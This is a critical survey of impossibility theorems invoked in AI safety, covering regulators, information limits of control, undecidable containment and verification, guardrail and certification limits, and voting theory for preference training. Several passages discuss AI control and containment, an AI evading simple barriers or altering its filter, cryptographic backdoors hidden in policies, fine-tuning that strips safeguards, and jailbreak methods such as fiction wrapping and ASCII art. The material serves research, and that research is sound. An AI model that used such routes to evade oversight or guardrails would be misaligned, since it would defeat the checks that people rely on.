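Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, and call those regulators unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, although Conant and Ashby introduce the problem as one where the regulator may have to work from other information. He also objects that a regulator that merely copies the state to its output would count as a "model", however complicated the system. Harwood adds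 that the function from states to actions may even be constant. If one action is best in every state, the optimal regulator always takes it, and nobody can learn anything about the system by studying the regulator.

Some summaries nevertheless repeat the theorem's title without its conditions. The *Law of Regulatory Models* page of Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, extends the claim to any regulator that can confine a system's fluctuations. Brcic and Yampolskiy are more careful here, noting that the theorem is about optimal control and that a sufficiently good regulator need not be optimal. This distinction matters for safety because the usual aim is to keep a system within acceptable bounds. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

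There are better theorems in the same spirit. Wentworth proves one in which the regulator receives information in two rounds and must store what it needs from the first. If it makes the best possible decisions, stores as little as it can, and may face a wide enough variety of tasks in the second round, then what it stores is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's state. This can reasonably be called a model, but the conditions are demanding.

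Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, do not require a regulator to be optimal. They count something as a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its environment stay within the acceptable states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently when new information arrives. But the beliefs may be trivial, as in their example of a doorstop, which holds a door open without any changing internal state. The observer can credit the doorstop with the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere acceptable, though no one has to take this interpretation seriously.

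A theorem guarantees a rich model only for a special class of regulators, since one that covers all regulators allows models with almost no content. Neither theorem shows that people need a detailed model of an AI system to keep it within safe bounds. They may well need one in practice, especially if the system looks for ways around simple barriers, but that would be a finding about such systems and barriers.

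### How much variety or information control requires

Ashby's law of requisite variety, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, is a counting argument. Suppose that a regulator faces *D* possible disturbances and has *R* possible responses, and that for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then each response can turn at most one disturbance into a given outcome, so at most *R* disturbances can lead to the same outcome, and there must be at least *D*/*R* different outcomes. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, no strategy can reduce the number of outcomes below four.

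Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the law as proved "under perfect information and infinite speed". This qualification makes little difference to the lower limit. Even a regulator that observes every disturbance instantly can't get below that limit, so a slower or less informed one can't either. The conditions do matter for the more optimistic reading, that a regulator with enough responses will succeed.

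The law of requisite variety applies only when different disturbances, met with the same response, lead to different outcomes. Many safety devices work because this premise is false for them. A circuit breaker responds to hundreds of different electrical faults in essentially one way, and each time the outcome is that no current flows. So even if a superintelligence has more possible actions than people have responses, it follows that people can't control it only if no single response can stop many different actions at once. A very capable system might find ways to disable such responses, but comparing the number of actions and responses doesn't show that it would.

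Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a similar limit in terms of information. They compare two ways of controlling a system. Closed-loop control uses information about the system's present state. Open-loop control doesn't, and in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), they compare it to a throttle or a hand brake. The limit is:

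`ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)`

The left side is the amount by which a closed-loop controller reduces the system's entropy. The first term on the right is the largest reduction that open-loop control could achieve over all starting distributions of the system. The last term is the mutual information between the system's state *X* and the controller's state *C*, which is the number of bits the controller gains by observing the system. Each bit gained therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states that the limit applies to a single round of observing and acting.

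Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a system that is either 0 or 1. The controller can leave the value alone or flip it. If both values are equally likely, acting without observing the system doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because both values remain equally likely. A controller that observes the value first can flip a 1 and leave a 0, so the result is always 0. It has observed one bit and removed one bit of entropy, which is the maximum the theorem allows.

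If the controller has a third possible action, "set the value to 0", it no longer needs to observe the value, because this action alone removes the whole bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd likewise write that a controller would not need information if it could use actions that lead several states to the same result. Brcic and Yampolskiy omit this open-loop term when they write that a controller can reduce entropy only up to the information it has observed. Their version of the result would make a hand brake impossible.

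The limit is more demanding when every available action increases uncertainty, as can happen in a chaotic system, where small differences between starting states grow quickly. The first term on the right is then negative, because even the best open-loop control increases uncertainty. If the best action still doubles the spread of possible states at every step, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to keep its uncertainty from growing.

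Whether the limit restricts people who oversee an AI system thus depends on which actions they can take. Restoring a network's weights from a saved copy is like setting the value to 0, because it works whatever the weights have become and nobody has to inspect them first. But it doesn't undo anything the system has already done elsewhere, and the wider world may behave more like the chaotic system.

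A low-entropy outcome can also be unsafe. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F. The outcome is almost certain, so the thermostat is excellent by the measure both of these entropy theorems use. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control and say that control requires more.

### No Free Lunch

The table's entries on learning include the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved, one of them with William Macready. Under these theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems.

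Suppose there are three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, and each has a correct label of 0 or 1. There are eight ways to label them, from 000 to 111. A learner sees the labels of *a* and *b* and has to guess the label of *c*. One learner always guesses that *c* has the same label as *b*. It is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, which is four of the eight. Another always guesses the opposite and is right for the other four. Any other rule does equally well, because each pair of labels the learner might see leaves exactly two possible labellings, one with *c* = 0 and one with *c* = 1, and any guess is right in one of them.

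This result depends on giving all eight labellings the same weight. Suppose instead that in 80% of problems all three inputs share a label, half the time 0 and half the time 1, and that the other six labellings divide the remaining 20% equally. The learner that copies the label of *b* is now right about 87% of the time, and its opposite about 13%. The learners are the same as before, but the first one's bias suits these problems.

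Brcic and Yampolskiy state the condition of equal weights and describe the theorems as a possible basis for many other limits on induction, such as unpredictability. Any entry based on the theorems also depends on that condition. The survey's entry on corrupted rewards (roughly, a learner that receives false reports of how well it is doing) has a proof of this type, and they mention that simplifying assumptions and enough cross-checking can avoid the problem.

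The bridging assumption here would be that the real world presents all conceivable problems equally often. The success of machine learning is strong evidence against this. The assumption would also undermine the worry it was meant to support, because if it prevented people from predicting an AI system, it would equally prevent the system from predicting people or anything else. Two more modest claims do hold for real systems. Past data can't justify a prediction without some assumption about how new cases resemble old ones, and a learner whose assumption suits its training data may do badly when conditions change.

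### When unlimited data is not enough

In No Free Lunch, observing the missing label would resolve the uncertainty. Non-identifiability is harder to escape, because two explanations fit all the data that anyone could collect by the same method. Brcic and Yampolskiy attribute it to mappings that send different causes to the same effect, which is also why the first sensor in the two-component example failed. The result about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour is another example of non-identifiability.

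The survey's example from machine learning concerns disentangled representations. A set of pictures might vary in a few independent factors, such as the position of an object and the brightness of the light. A representation is disentangled if it has a separate number for each factor. Researchers hoped that a network could learn such a representation from unlabelled pictures alone. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general without assumptions about the data and the learning method.

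A special case shows why. Suppose two factors *p* and *q* are independent and have the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero. Then (*p* + *q*)/√2 and (*p* − *q*)/√2 are also independent and have that same distribution, but each mixes both original factors. Any process that makes pictures from *p* and *q* has a counterpart that makes the same pictures, equally often, from the new pair. A learner that sees only pictures can't tell which pair produced them, however many it sees. Locatello and colleagues proved that such alternatives exist whenever there are two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution.

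They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. A model's random seed and hyperparameters tended to matter more than the choice of method. This suggests that the ambiguity affected the methods then in use in practice, though it doesn't prove anything about future methods.

Later work recovers the factors by giving the learner information that it lacks in the impossibility theorem. In 2020 Locatello and colleagues showed that pairs of pictures can be enough if some factors stay the same within each pair while others change, even when nobody tells the learner which ones changed. In the same year Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues considered learners that also receive another variable, such as the time or a class label. These learners can recover the factors, apart from their order and a separate rescaling or distortion of each one, if the factors are independent once that variable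 is known and the variable affects their distributions in enough different ways. Checking either result's conditions on real data may be difficult.

Of these theorems, the one on disentanglement is closest to the problem of interpreting a neural network, because in both cases several descriptions may fit the same numbers. But the learner in the theorem has to guess a hidden process from samples of its output, while a researcher studying a trained network has the process itself. The researcher can test a proposed description of what an activation does by changing that activation, running the network again and seeing how the answer changes. Being able to run such tests doesn't guarantee that there is a description both accurate and short enough for a person to follow.

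## Undecidability: containing, verifying and certifying an AI system

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no algorithm can prove, before anyone runs a superintelligence, that the system will do no harm. The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

### From a harm-checker to a halting-checker

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two tasks. `Harm(R, D)` decides whether a program *R*, given data *D* about the state of the world, will harm people. `Control(R, D)` blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. They also assume an explicit operation, `HarmHumans()`, that harms people and takes a finite time, which keeps the difficulty of defining harm out of the argument. The proof then takes four steps:

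1. Suppose that `Harm` always finishes and always answers correctly.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a program `HaltHarm` that first runs *T* on *I*, isolated from the outside world, and then calls `HarmHumans()`.
3. If *T* halts on *I*, `HaltHarm` goes on to do harm. If *T* runs for ever, `HaltHarm` never reaches its second line and harms nobody.
4. The answer that `Harm` gives about `HaltHarm` therefore reveals whether *T* halts on *I*. No algorithm can do that for every *T* and *I*, so there is no such `Harm`.

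This is the construction behind Rice's theorem, except that the program causes harm instead of returning 0, and the proof is correct. Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that solving the harming problem requires simulating the program. The proof doesn't need this claim, which is false in general, since we can tell that a one-line program that prints "Hello" is harmless without running it.

To extend the theorem from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program from its text. Without this premise, a critic could object that an AI system is a single program, whereas undecidability is a property of classes of cases. The premise answers the objection because the possible inputs to a single machine can form such a class. If the machine carries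 out whatever its input describes, then for every *T* and *I* it can be given the input "run *T* on *I*, then do harm". No algorithm can then decide, for every input, whether this machine will do harm.

### Would a superintelligence run any program?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied the following month. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the proof but objects to the premise. It argues that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved aren't arbitrary either, and a sensible system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that although people can carry out any program by hand,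 they choose what to compute for reasons, and nobody would call them unpredictable in principle.

This is a good reply, because being able to run any program is different from acting on the result of whatever program one receives. The proof depends on this difference. In step 2, *T* can be any program, and running it is harmless only because it is isolated. Similarly, a web browser runs whatever script a page contains but is supposed to keep the script away from the rest of the computer. When this isolation fails, the cause is a mistake in one particular program, which somebody can look for and fix.

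CSER's further claim that it takes "deliberate effort" to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle is less convincing. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, which are the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before they halt. The best five-state machine they knew of runs for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines had resisted every attempt to show that they never halt. Nobody designed those machines to be difficult. They turn up when people list all the small ones. (In 2024 a group of volunteers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, so hard cases can also give way one at a time.)

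The evidence about typical cases favours CSER. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) reports simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to refer to the checker, and concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". But random programs are not much like trained networks, and a superintelligence might have reasons to be adversarial.

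If CSER is wrong and a superintelligence does run any program and may act on the result, the theorem shows that `Control` cannot both stop every harmful run and permit every harmless one. It leaves open a control system that stops every harmful run and some harmless ones, though a system that blocked every run would be useless.

The proof also doesn't rule out intervening while the program runs. It treats harm as a single labelled operation, so a supervisor could let the program run and refuse the call to `HarmHumans()` when it comes, without having to predict it. Real harm isn't labelled, and a plan made of innocent-looking steps may be impossible to stop by the time anyone recognises it. This is a serious objection to relying on interception, but it doesn't depend on computability theory.

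Alfonseca and colleagues describe the practical consequence as, at best, "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Yampolskiy, who thinks powerful AI is uncontainable, grants that they prove their result "but only for arbitrary programs". IMDEA Networks, the research institute of one of the co-authors, went further in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, announcing that the team had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI would not be possible.

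### Verification and robot ethics

Yampolskiy introduced unverifiability in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). According to Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Yampolskiy used the term loosely, claiming that nobody can completely verify mathematical proofs, computer programs or the behavior of intelligent agents.

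The containment proof also applies to software verification if `HarmHumans()` is replaced with any operation that breaks the specification, because a perfect verifier could then decide whether any program halts. However, a computer can check a fully formal mathematical proof line by line and always finish. The checking program may have a bug, but that is an ordinary doubt about one program. Brcic and Yampolskiy's label of "proven" for unverifiability therefore fits arbitrary software, but not everything the word covers.

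The survey also marks "unverifiability of robot ethics" as proven, citing a 2021 paper by Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann. The halting problem is enough to prove this result too, because a robot can be programmed to run *T* on *I* and then break a moral rule. The argument doesn't depend on ethics, since the same reasoning shows that no algorithm can tell, for every robot program, whether the robot will ever wave.

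Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, look at the robot's own decision instead. They adapt the trolley problem, in which somebody must choose whom to save from a runaway tram, so that one of a robot's two options is clearly better but the halting problem prevents the robot from working out which. They call the situation "admittedly artificial". As with halting, the impossibility applies only to a robot that must handle every situation of this kind, not just one. A human in the robot's place would have no general method either. The result limits what anyone can demand of a moral agent that has to compute its choices, and gives no reason to think that machines are worse at ethics than people.

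Alfonseca and colleagues also overstate Rice's theorem when they write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and they apply this to whether a machine displays superintelligence. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem concerns only what a machine computes, not traits of the machine itself, such as having exactly 100 states. Fox counts running time and memory use among those traits. He concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral is not necessarily impossible, because it depends on how one defines the trait. His correction does not affect the theorem about harm, because its proof relies directly on the halting problem.

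Fox's distinction is useful to engineers because a checker can always decide whether a program meets a requirement about its text, such as containing no instruction for opening a network connection.

### Accepting only what one can prove safe

Practical checkers get round Rice's theorem by replacing a question about what a program does with a stricter question about its text. A type checker, which many programming languages include, makes sure that a program never treats a piece of text as a number or the reverse. Suppose a programmer promises that a function will return a number, and writes:

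`if n = n then 5 else "five"`

The condition is always true, so the function always returns 5, as promised. A typical type checker rejects it anyway, because it requires both branches to contain numbers and doesn't check which one will run. This rule is easy to apply. Logicians call such a checker sound because every program it accepts is safe, which here means that it never returns text, and incomplete because it also rejects some safe programs.

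A larger example is the seL4 kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires, assuming that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware work correctly. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. They designed the kernel with the proof in mind and kept to a subset of C. They could not use code outside that subset, even if it would never have misbehaved.

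Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such methods could help with superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligent machine would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would take the state of the world as its input, and that problems such as epidemics and poverty do not allow the restrictions that verification needs. The point about languages is weak, because C is Turing-complete in the sense they mean and Klein's team still verified a program written in it. The point about restrictions is stronger, although it is a forecast about engineering that no theorem supports. Nobody has verified anything remotely as capable as a current language model the way Klein's team verified seL4, and staying within provable designs might rule out most of what makes AI valuable.

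In a preprint dated November 2026, Pérez-Acle examines how much a sound checker has to give up. He imagines a gatekeeper who reads the programs that an AI assistant writes and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never perform an operation he calls opening the safe. The assistant submits a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program obeys the rule exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have failed to settle that conjecture for nearly three centuries, so a cautious gatekeeper has to refuse the program.

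The main theorem assumes deterministic programs in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory. It also assumes that the gatekeeper may rely only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time, such as the number of steps after which a program opens the safe. Under these assumptions, a gatekeeper who runs an isolated copy of each program will eventually catch every unsafe one, but no finite set of rules can certify all the safe ones. This is stronger than saying that no checker always reaches a verdict, because for some safe programs the gatekeeper will never find valid evidence of safety, even with unlimited time to search.

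Other rules are even harder to check, such as the rule that a program's published report must be the same whatever its secret input. If the reports for two secret inputs differ at some word, the gatekeeper has found a leak. But if the only difference is that one report has stopped growing, he can't tell whether it is finished or slow, so he can't confirm some leaks either.

Adding rules never closes the gap. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook of *n* bits misses a compliant program of about *n* bits. If the rule covers only the first *T* steps, the gatekeeper can in principle close the gap by running the program for *T* steps and checking whether it complied. But a checker that is always right must run for nearly that long on some programs, so checking a rule about the first trillion steps may take about a trillion steps.

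To get around undecidability, the gatekeeper can stop asking for a verdict on every program. He then needs a checkable list that includes every program he must admit and none that he must refuse. Programs in neither group may be on the list or off it. If he must admit only programs without loops, for instance, such a list is easy to write. Whether those programs are enough depends on the job.

### Systems built to halt and systems that change themselves

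*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024; published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025) recommends that developers avoid building arbitrary AI systems rather than try to check them. The paper starts with a judge, a program that reads an AI system's input and output and returns true or false. No algorithm can decide for every AI system whether it satisfies the judge on every input. This result is Rice's theorem, so this half of the paper needs no further checking.

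The other half is constructive. If developers start with a finite set of models that provably satisfy the judge, and combine them only by operations that provably preserve this property, every system they build will also satisfy the judge. There are infinitely many such systems, but many good ones can't be built this way.

A still simpler design runs the judge as part of the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a fixed output that the judge is known to accept. For example, a network that reports its confidence as a number might pass every answer through a function that forces it to lie between 0 and 1. We can then prove that the result is in range without understanding the network. Both the network and the judge must always halt, which a standard neural network does because each run takes a fixed number of operations. The harder part, as Melo and colleagues say, is writing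 a judge that captures what people want.

A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, so developers set a maximum length to guarantee that it stops. This guarantee can fail when an agent calls the model repeatedly, because the maximum applies to each call and not to the whole run. Melo and colleagues therefore want a counter, or some other built-in mechanism, that forces the entire system into a final state.

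Melo and colleagues go too far when they suggest that halting alone makes alignment decidable. Take a program that reads a number *n*, runs *T* on input *I* for *n* steps, and outputs "harm" if *T* has stopped by then and "fine" if it hasn't. This program always halts, but deciding whether it outputs "harm" for some *n* means deciding whether *T* halts on *I*. A fixed limit on the total number of steps would make the question decidable, because the program could read only a limited amount of input, leaving a finite though possibly astronomical number of cases to check. Melo and colleagues concede that a decidable problem may be intractable, and that a system which always halts may still be misaligned.

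Gumbau Mezquita, in a preprint of June 2026, objects that their solution fails once a system can rewrite itself. He accepts that one can in principle verify a single finite system at a single moment. But a guarantee for a self-modifying system would have to cover every finite configuration it might adopt next. In support of his objection, he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list exactly those statements of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") that are true in every finite structure. This theorem applies only if there is no limit on the size of the structures. A fixed amount of memory sets such a limit, so the theorem does not apply to a system that modifies itself within one, and the remaining difficulty is the enormous number of cases to check.

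He then represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. No algorithm can decide, for every program that is safe now, whether its successor will also be safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe through the change. He concludes that automatic certification can last only for a system that has stopped changing what it does, and that such a system is no longer general.

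The dichotomy doesn't follow for individual systems. Suppose the network behind the 0-to-1 filter keeps learning for ever and can rewrite anything except the filter. Its behaviour may never settle, but the filtered output will always be between 0 and 1. Gumbau Mezquita calls such arrangements "shielding" and counts them as a sacrifice, because the system is no longer free to change itself in every way. The system does lose that freedom, but whether it also stops being general depends on what he means by "general". A harder question in practice is whether a very capable system could find a way to alter the filter.

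He also argues that handing verification to another AI doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI system would have to be one itself and would need its own supervisor. But an auditor need not be as clever as the system it audits. In proof-carrying code, which he also discusses, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the user checks the proof. Finding the proof may take great ingenuity, but the checker can be a short program that people have examined line by line. This avoids an endless chain of supervisors, though some safe programs will again fail to qualify because their suppliers can't find a proof.

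The worry about change is well founded even without these theorems. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, point out that developers declare a model aligned after a fixed set of tests and then keep updating it. They cite work in which further training on a few examples, some of them harmless, removed a model's safeguards. They argue that tests which look only at inputs and outputs cannot guarantee alignment after an update. The reason is that two models can give the same answers today and react differently to the same further training.

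### Guardrails and certificates

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a December 2025 preprint, Vassilev of NIST, the US government's standards institute, claims to extend Gödel's theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests to a language model. He states that for any checker there is a truth it can't confirm by any proof, and concludes that no policy will block every adversarial prompt.

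The unprovable truth in his proof has the form "every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. This comes from Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which shows that, past a certain size, a formal system can't prove of any particular text that no short program produces it. The conclusion about evasion doesn't follow from this theorem, because the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt has nothing to do with whether a filter will block the prompt. For example, a text search is enough to enforce a policy of refusing every prompt that contains the word "bomb", and no prompt can evade it, even though there are still unprovable truths of Chaitin's kind about those prompts.

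The version for finite prompts has a further gap. The theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm, but in one of Vassilev's two cases the statement about *x* is false. He counts the theorem as satisfied in that case because the checker can't confirm the statement.

People often get past guardrails, and Vassilev lists many of their methods, such as wrapping a request in fiction or spelling a forbidden word in ASCII art. This experience is better evidence for his conclusion than his proof is. Großmann also reports a result that comes closer to what Vassilev wanted to show. In 2026, Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This result applies to specially constructed models and to filters with limited computing time, so its scope is much clearer.

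Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, describes a trilemma in which a procedure for certifying AI systems can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A procedure is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. An exhaustive solver for small networks is sound and complete but may take exponentially long. Tools that compute safe bounds on a network's output are sound and fast but leave many cases unresolved. A procedure that always answers "aligned" is fast and never rejects an aligned system, but it is unsound because it also certifies misaligned ones.

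Agarwal bases this on two theorems. The first is that a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable if the class of systems is sufficiently expressive. For ordinary networks, the proof uses a known hardness result and the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and for Turing-complete architectures it uses Rice's theorem. The second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. It also assumes that for any finite set of test inputs, there are two systems that behave alike on those inputs although only one is aligned. A fast procedure can run only finitely many tests, so it must give both systems the same verdict.

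The second proof works only if the procedure does nothing except test the system. By Agarwal's own definition, though, the procedure receives the system itself, so it could read the parameters. In her running example, a classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, but reading the threshold can. A single test at 0.05 would also distinguish them, because the first classifier outputs 1 there and the second outputs 0. A procedure that relied on this test alone would never pass a misaligned classifier, and the only aligned classifier it would reject is the one whose threshold is exactly 0.05.

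Agarwal also says that the second barrier would remain if P = NP. This is wrong for a procedure that can read parameters, since a fast method for all NP problems would also check the networks and properties in her first theorem quickly and without error. The trilemma still holds if P ≠ NP, because the first theorem establishes it. The second barrier is best read as a statement about outsiders who can only test the system, and Großmann words it roughly this way, as a limit on what finite observations can certify.

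Her paper is a preprint, like those by Pérez-Acle, Gumbau Mezquita and Vassilev, and nobody appears to have published an independent check of any of the four. The classical theorems they use are well established, so mistakes are more likely in the steps that apply those theorems to AI, which is where Vassilev's and Agarwal's arguments went wrong.

### Finite networks: decidable but hard

Undecidability arises only for programs with no fixed limit on time or memory. Agarwal remarks that deployed language models have fixed context windows and numbers of limited precision, so they are not strictly Turing-complete and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them. A finite system could in principle be tested on every input, but this would take too long in practice. An input of 300 bits, a few words of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

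Complexity theory can help determine whether a cleverer method could avoid most of this work. The best-known result on neural networks concerns ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But *k* units can form up to 2ᵏ patterns. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes such a network break a simple linear rule is NP-complete. Checking that a given input breaks the rule is quick, but if P ≠ NP, no method can quickly find such an input or rule one out in every case.

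Großmann collects this result with others about the difficulty of verification. In order of increasing difficulty, they run as follows:

| What somebody wants to verify | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A simple property of a ReLU network | NP-complete |
| A rule about the order of events in a finite-state system | PSPACE-complete (needs modest memory, but every known method may take exponential time) |
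| A simple property of a unique-hard-attention transformer | EXPSPACE-complete (may need exponential memory) |
| A non-trivial property of what an arbitrary program computes | Undecidable |

The 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues concerns unique-hard-attention transformers, a simplified model in which each attention unit looks at exactly one position in the text. The transformers in use take weighted averages over many positions. The result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because mathematicians have proved that no EXPSPACE-complete problem has a fast general solution. It also shows that the problem is decidable for these simplified transformers.

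In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, a preprint from November 2026, a ReLU network only four units wide becomes Turing-complete when its output is repeatedly fed back in as input. The construction stores a Turing machine's tape in the digits of a number between 0 and 1, so it needs both unlimited digits and unlimited repetition. Real hardware rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits. However, an agent built around a language model can run for a very long time and write to files, and the more storage it can use, the less reassuring it is that the storage is finite.

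All of these are worst-case results, and the worst case may be far from the networks that people want to check. Katz and colleagues used their own method to verify several properties of networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network again had 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, but the solver could rule out most of them without checking each one. Today's language models have many billions of parameters, so success at 300 units is little evidence that they can be verified. A more basic obstacle is that nobody has a formula for "never help a poisoner" comparable to the numerical rule "never advise a pilot to turn left when the other aircraft is close on the left".

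A deliberate opponent can make the worst case happen. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), another preprint, uses cryptography to argue this. Suppose a policy (a rule that assigns an action to every input) behaves well except when the input is a secret password, and stores the password only in scrambled form. Someone who reads the whole policy can see the scrambled version, but finding an input that triggers the bad behaviour is as hard as breaking the cipher. According to the theorem, for any efficient alignment procedure that preserves a system's capabilities, one can construct a sufficiently complex policy whose backdoor survives the procedure, so verifying the result remains hard.

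The premises are that the cryptography is secure and that somebody, or something in training, introduced the backdoor. A developer who controls the whole training process and trusts everyone involved has some protection against a person planting one. A company that downloads a model from a stranger has no such protection, so the hardness of verification is already a practical problem for it.

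## Combining conflicting values: theorems about voting, populations, fairness and safe advice

Even a developer who could verify any property of an AI system would have to choose which property to verify, and people want different things. Several entries in the catalogues concern this choice. Brcic and Yampolskiy give a plain Y to four of them, on voting, population ethics, AI alignment and fairness, and class all four as trade-offs. Each theorem shows that several attractive conditions cannot all hold, so the practical question is which one a given system drops and what the consequences are.

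### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1950, is about methods for turning several people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He considered four conditions:

- **Ranking:** whatever the individual rankings are, the method produces a consistent group ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
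- **Independence:** how the group ranks A against B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose preferences the group follows whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all four. Majority voting is the natural candidate, and three voters are enough to defeat it:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
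| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a loop called a Condorcet cycle. Majority voting therefore fails the ranking condition, although it satisfies the other three.

The Borda count gives up independence instead. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite and one to their second choice. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, B wins by 7 points to A's 6. If the last two voters change their ranking to B, A, C, A wins by 8 to 7, although no voter has changed the order in which they rank A and B.

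In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2018) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems. He says the theorem depends on nobody being able to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and on voters needing a reason to be honest. He is right about the first constraint. The voting methods Arrow's theorem covers use only rankings, and a system that knew how much each outcome mattered to each person could add those amounts up instead. But Arrow's proof doesn't involve honesty. The second constraint comes from a related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that any voting method with three or more possible winners and no dictator sometimes rewards a voter for lying.

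Lying is a practical concern if annotators want to influence a model. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) extends the problem to group rankings, where no method can respect unanimity, treat all voters alike and never reward a lie. Picking a person at random and following that person's preferences avoids this, because nobody then has a reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes this "random dictatorship" as its main example.

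### Training a model on many people's preferences

In training from human feedback, people usually compare two answers at a time, and a reward model fitted to these comparisons scores every answer. The standard Bradley–Terry method assumes that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that such a model is a method for combining preferences, so it must fail one of the classical conditions, and recommends that developers report which one.

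In its simplest form, with scores that can be any numbers, the standard method ranks the answers as the Borda count does, so it violates independence. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs alternatives to the usual loss function, which measures how badly the scores fit the comparisons. These alternatives approximate other voting rules, so a developer can choose the rule deliberately.

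No choice of scores can represent a Condorcet cycle, since A can't score above B, B above C and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no cycles, some set of scores agrees with every majority. They also prove that with at least three labellers, cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. This result assumes that labellers rank answers partly at random, with better answers more likely to come near the top.

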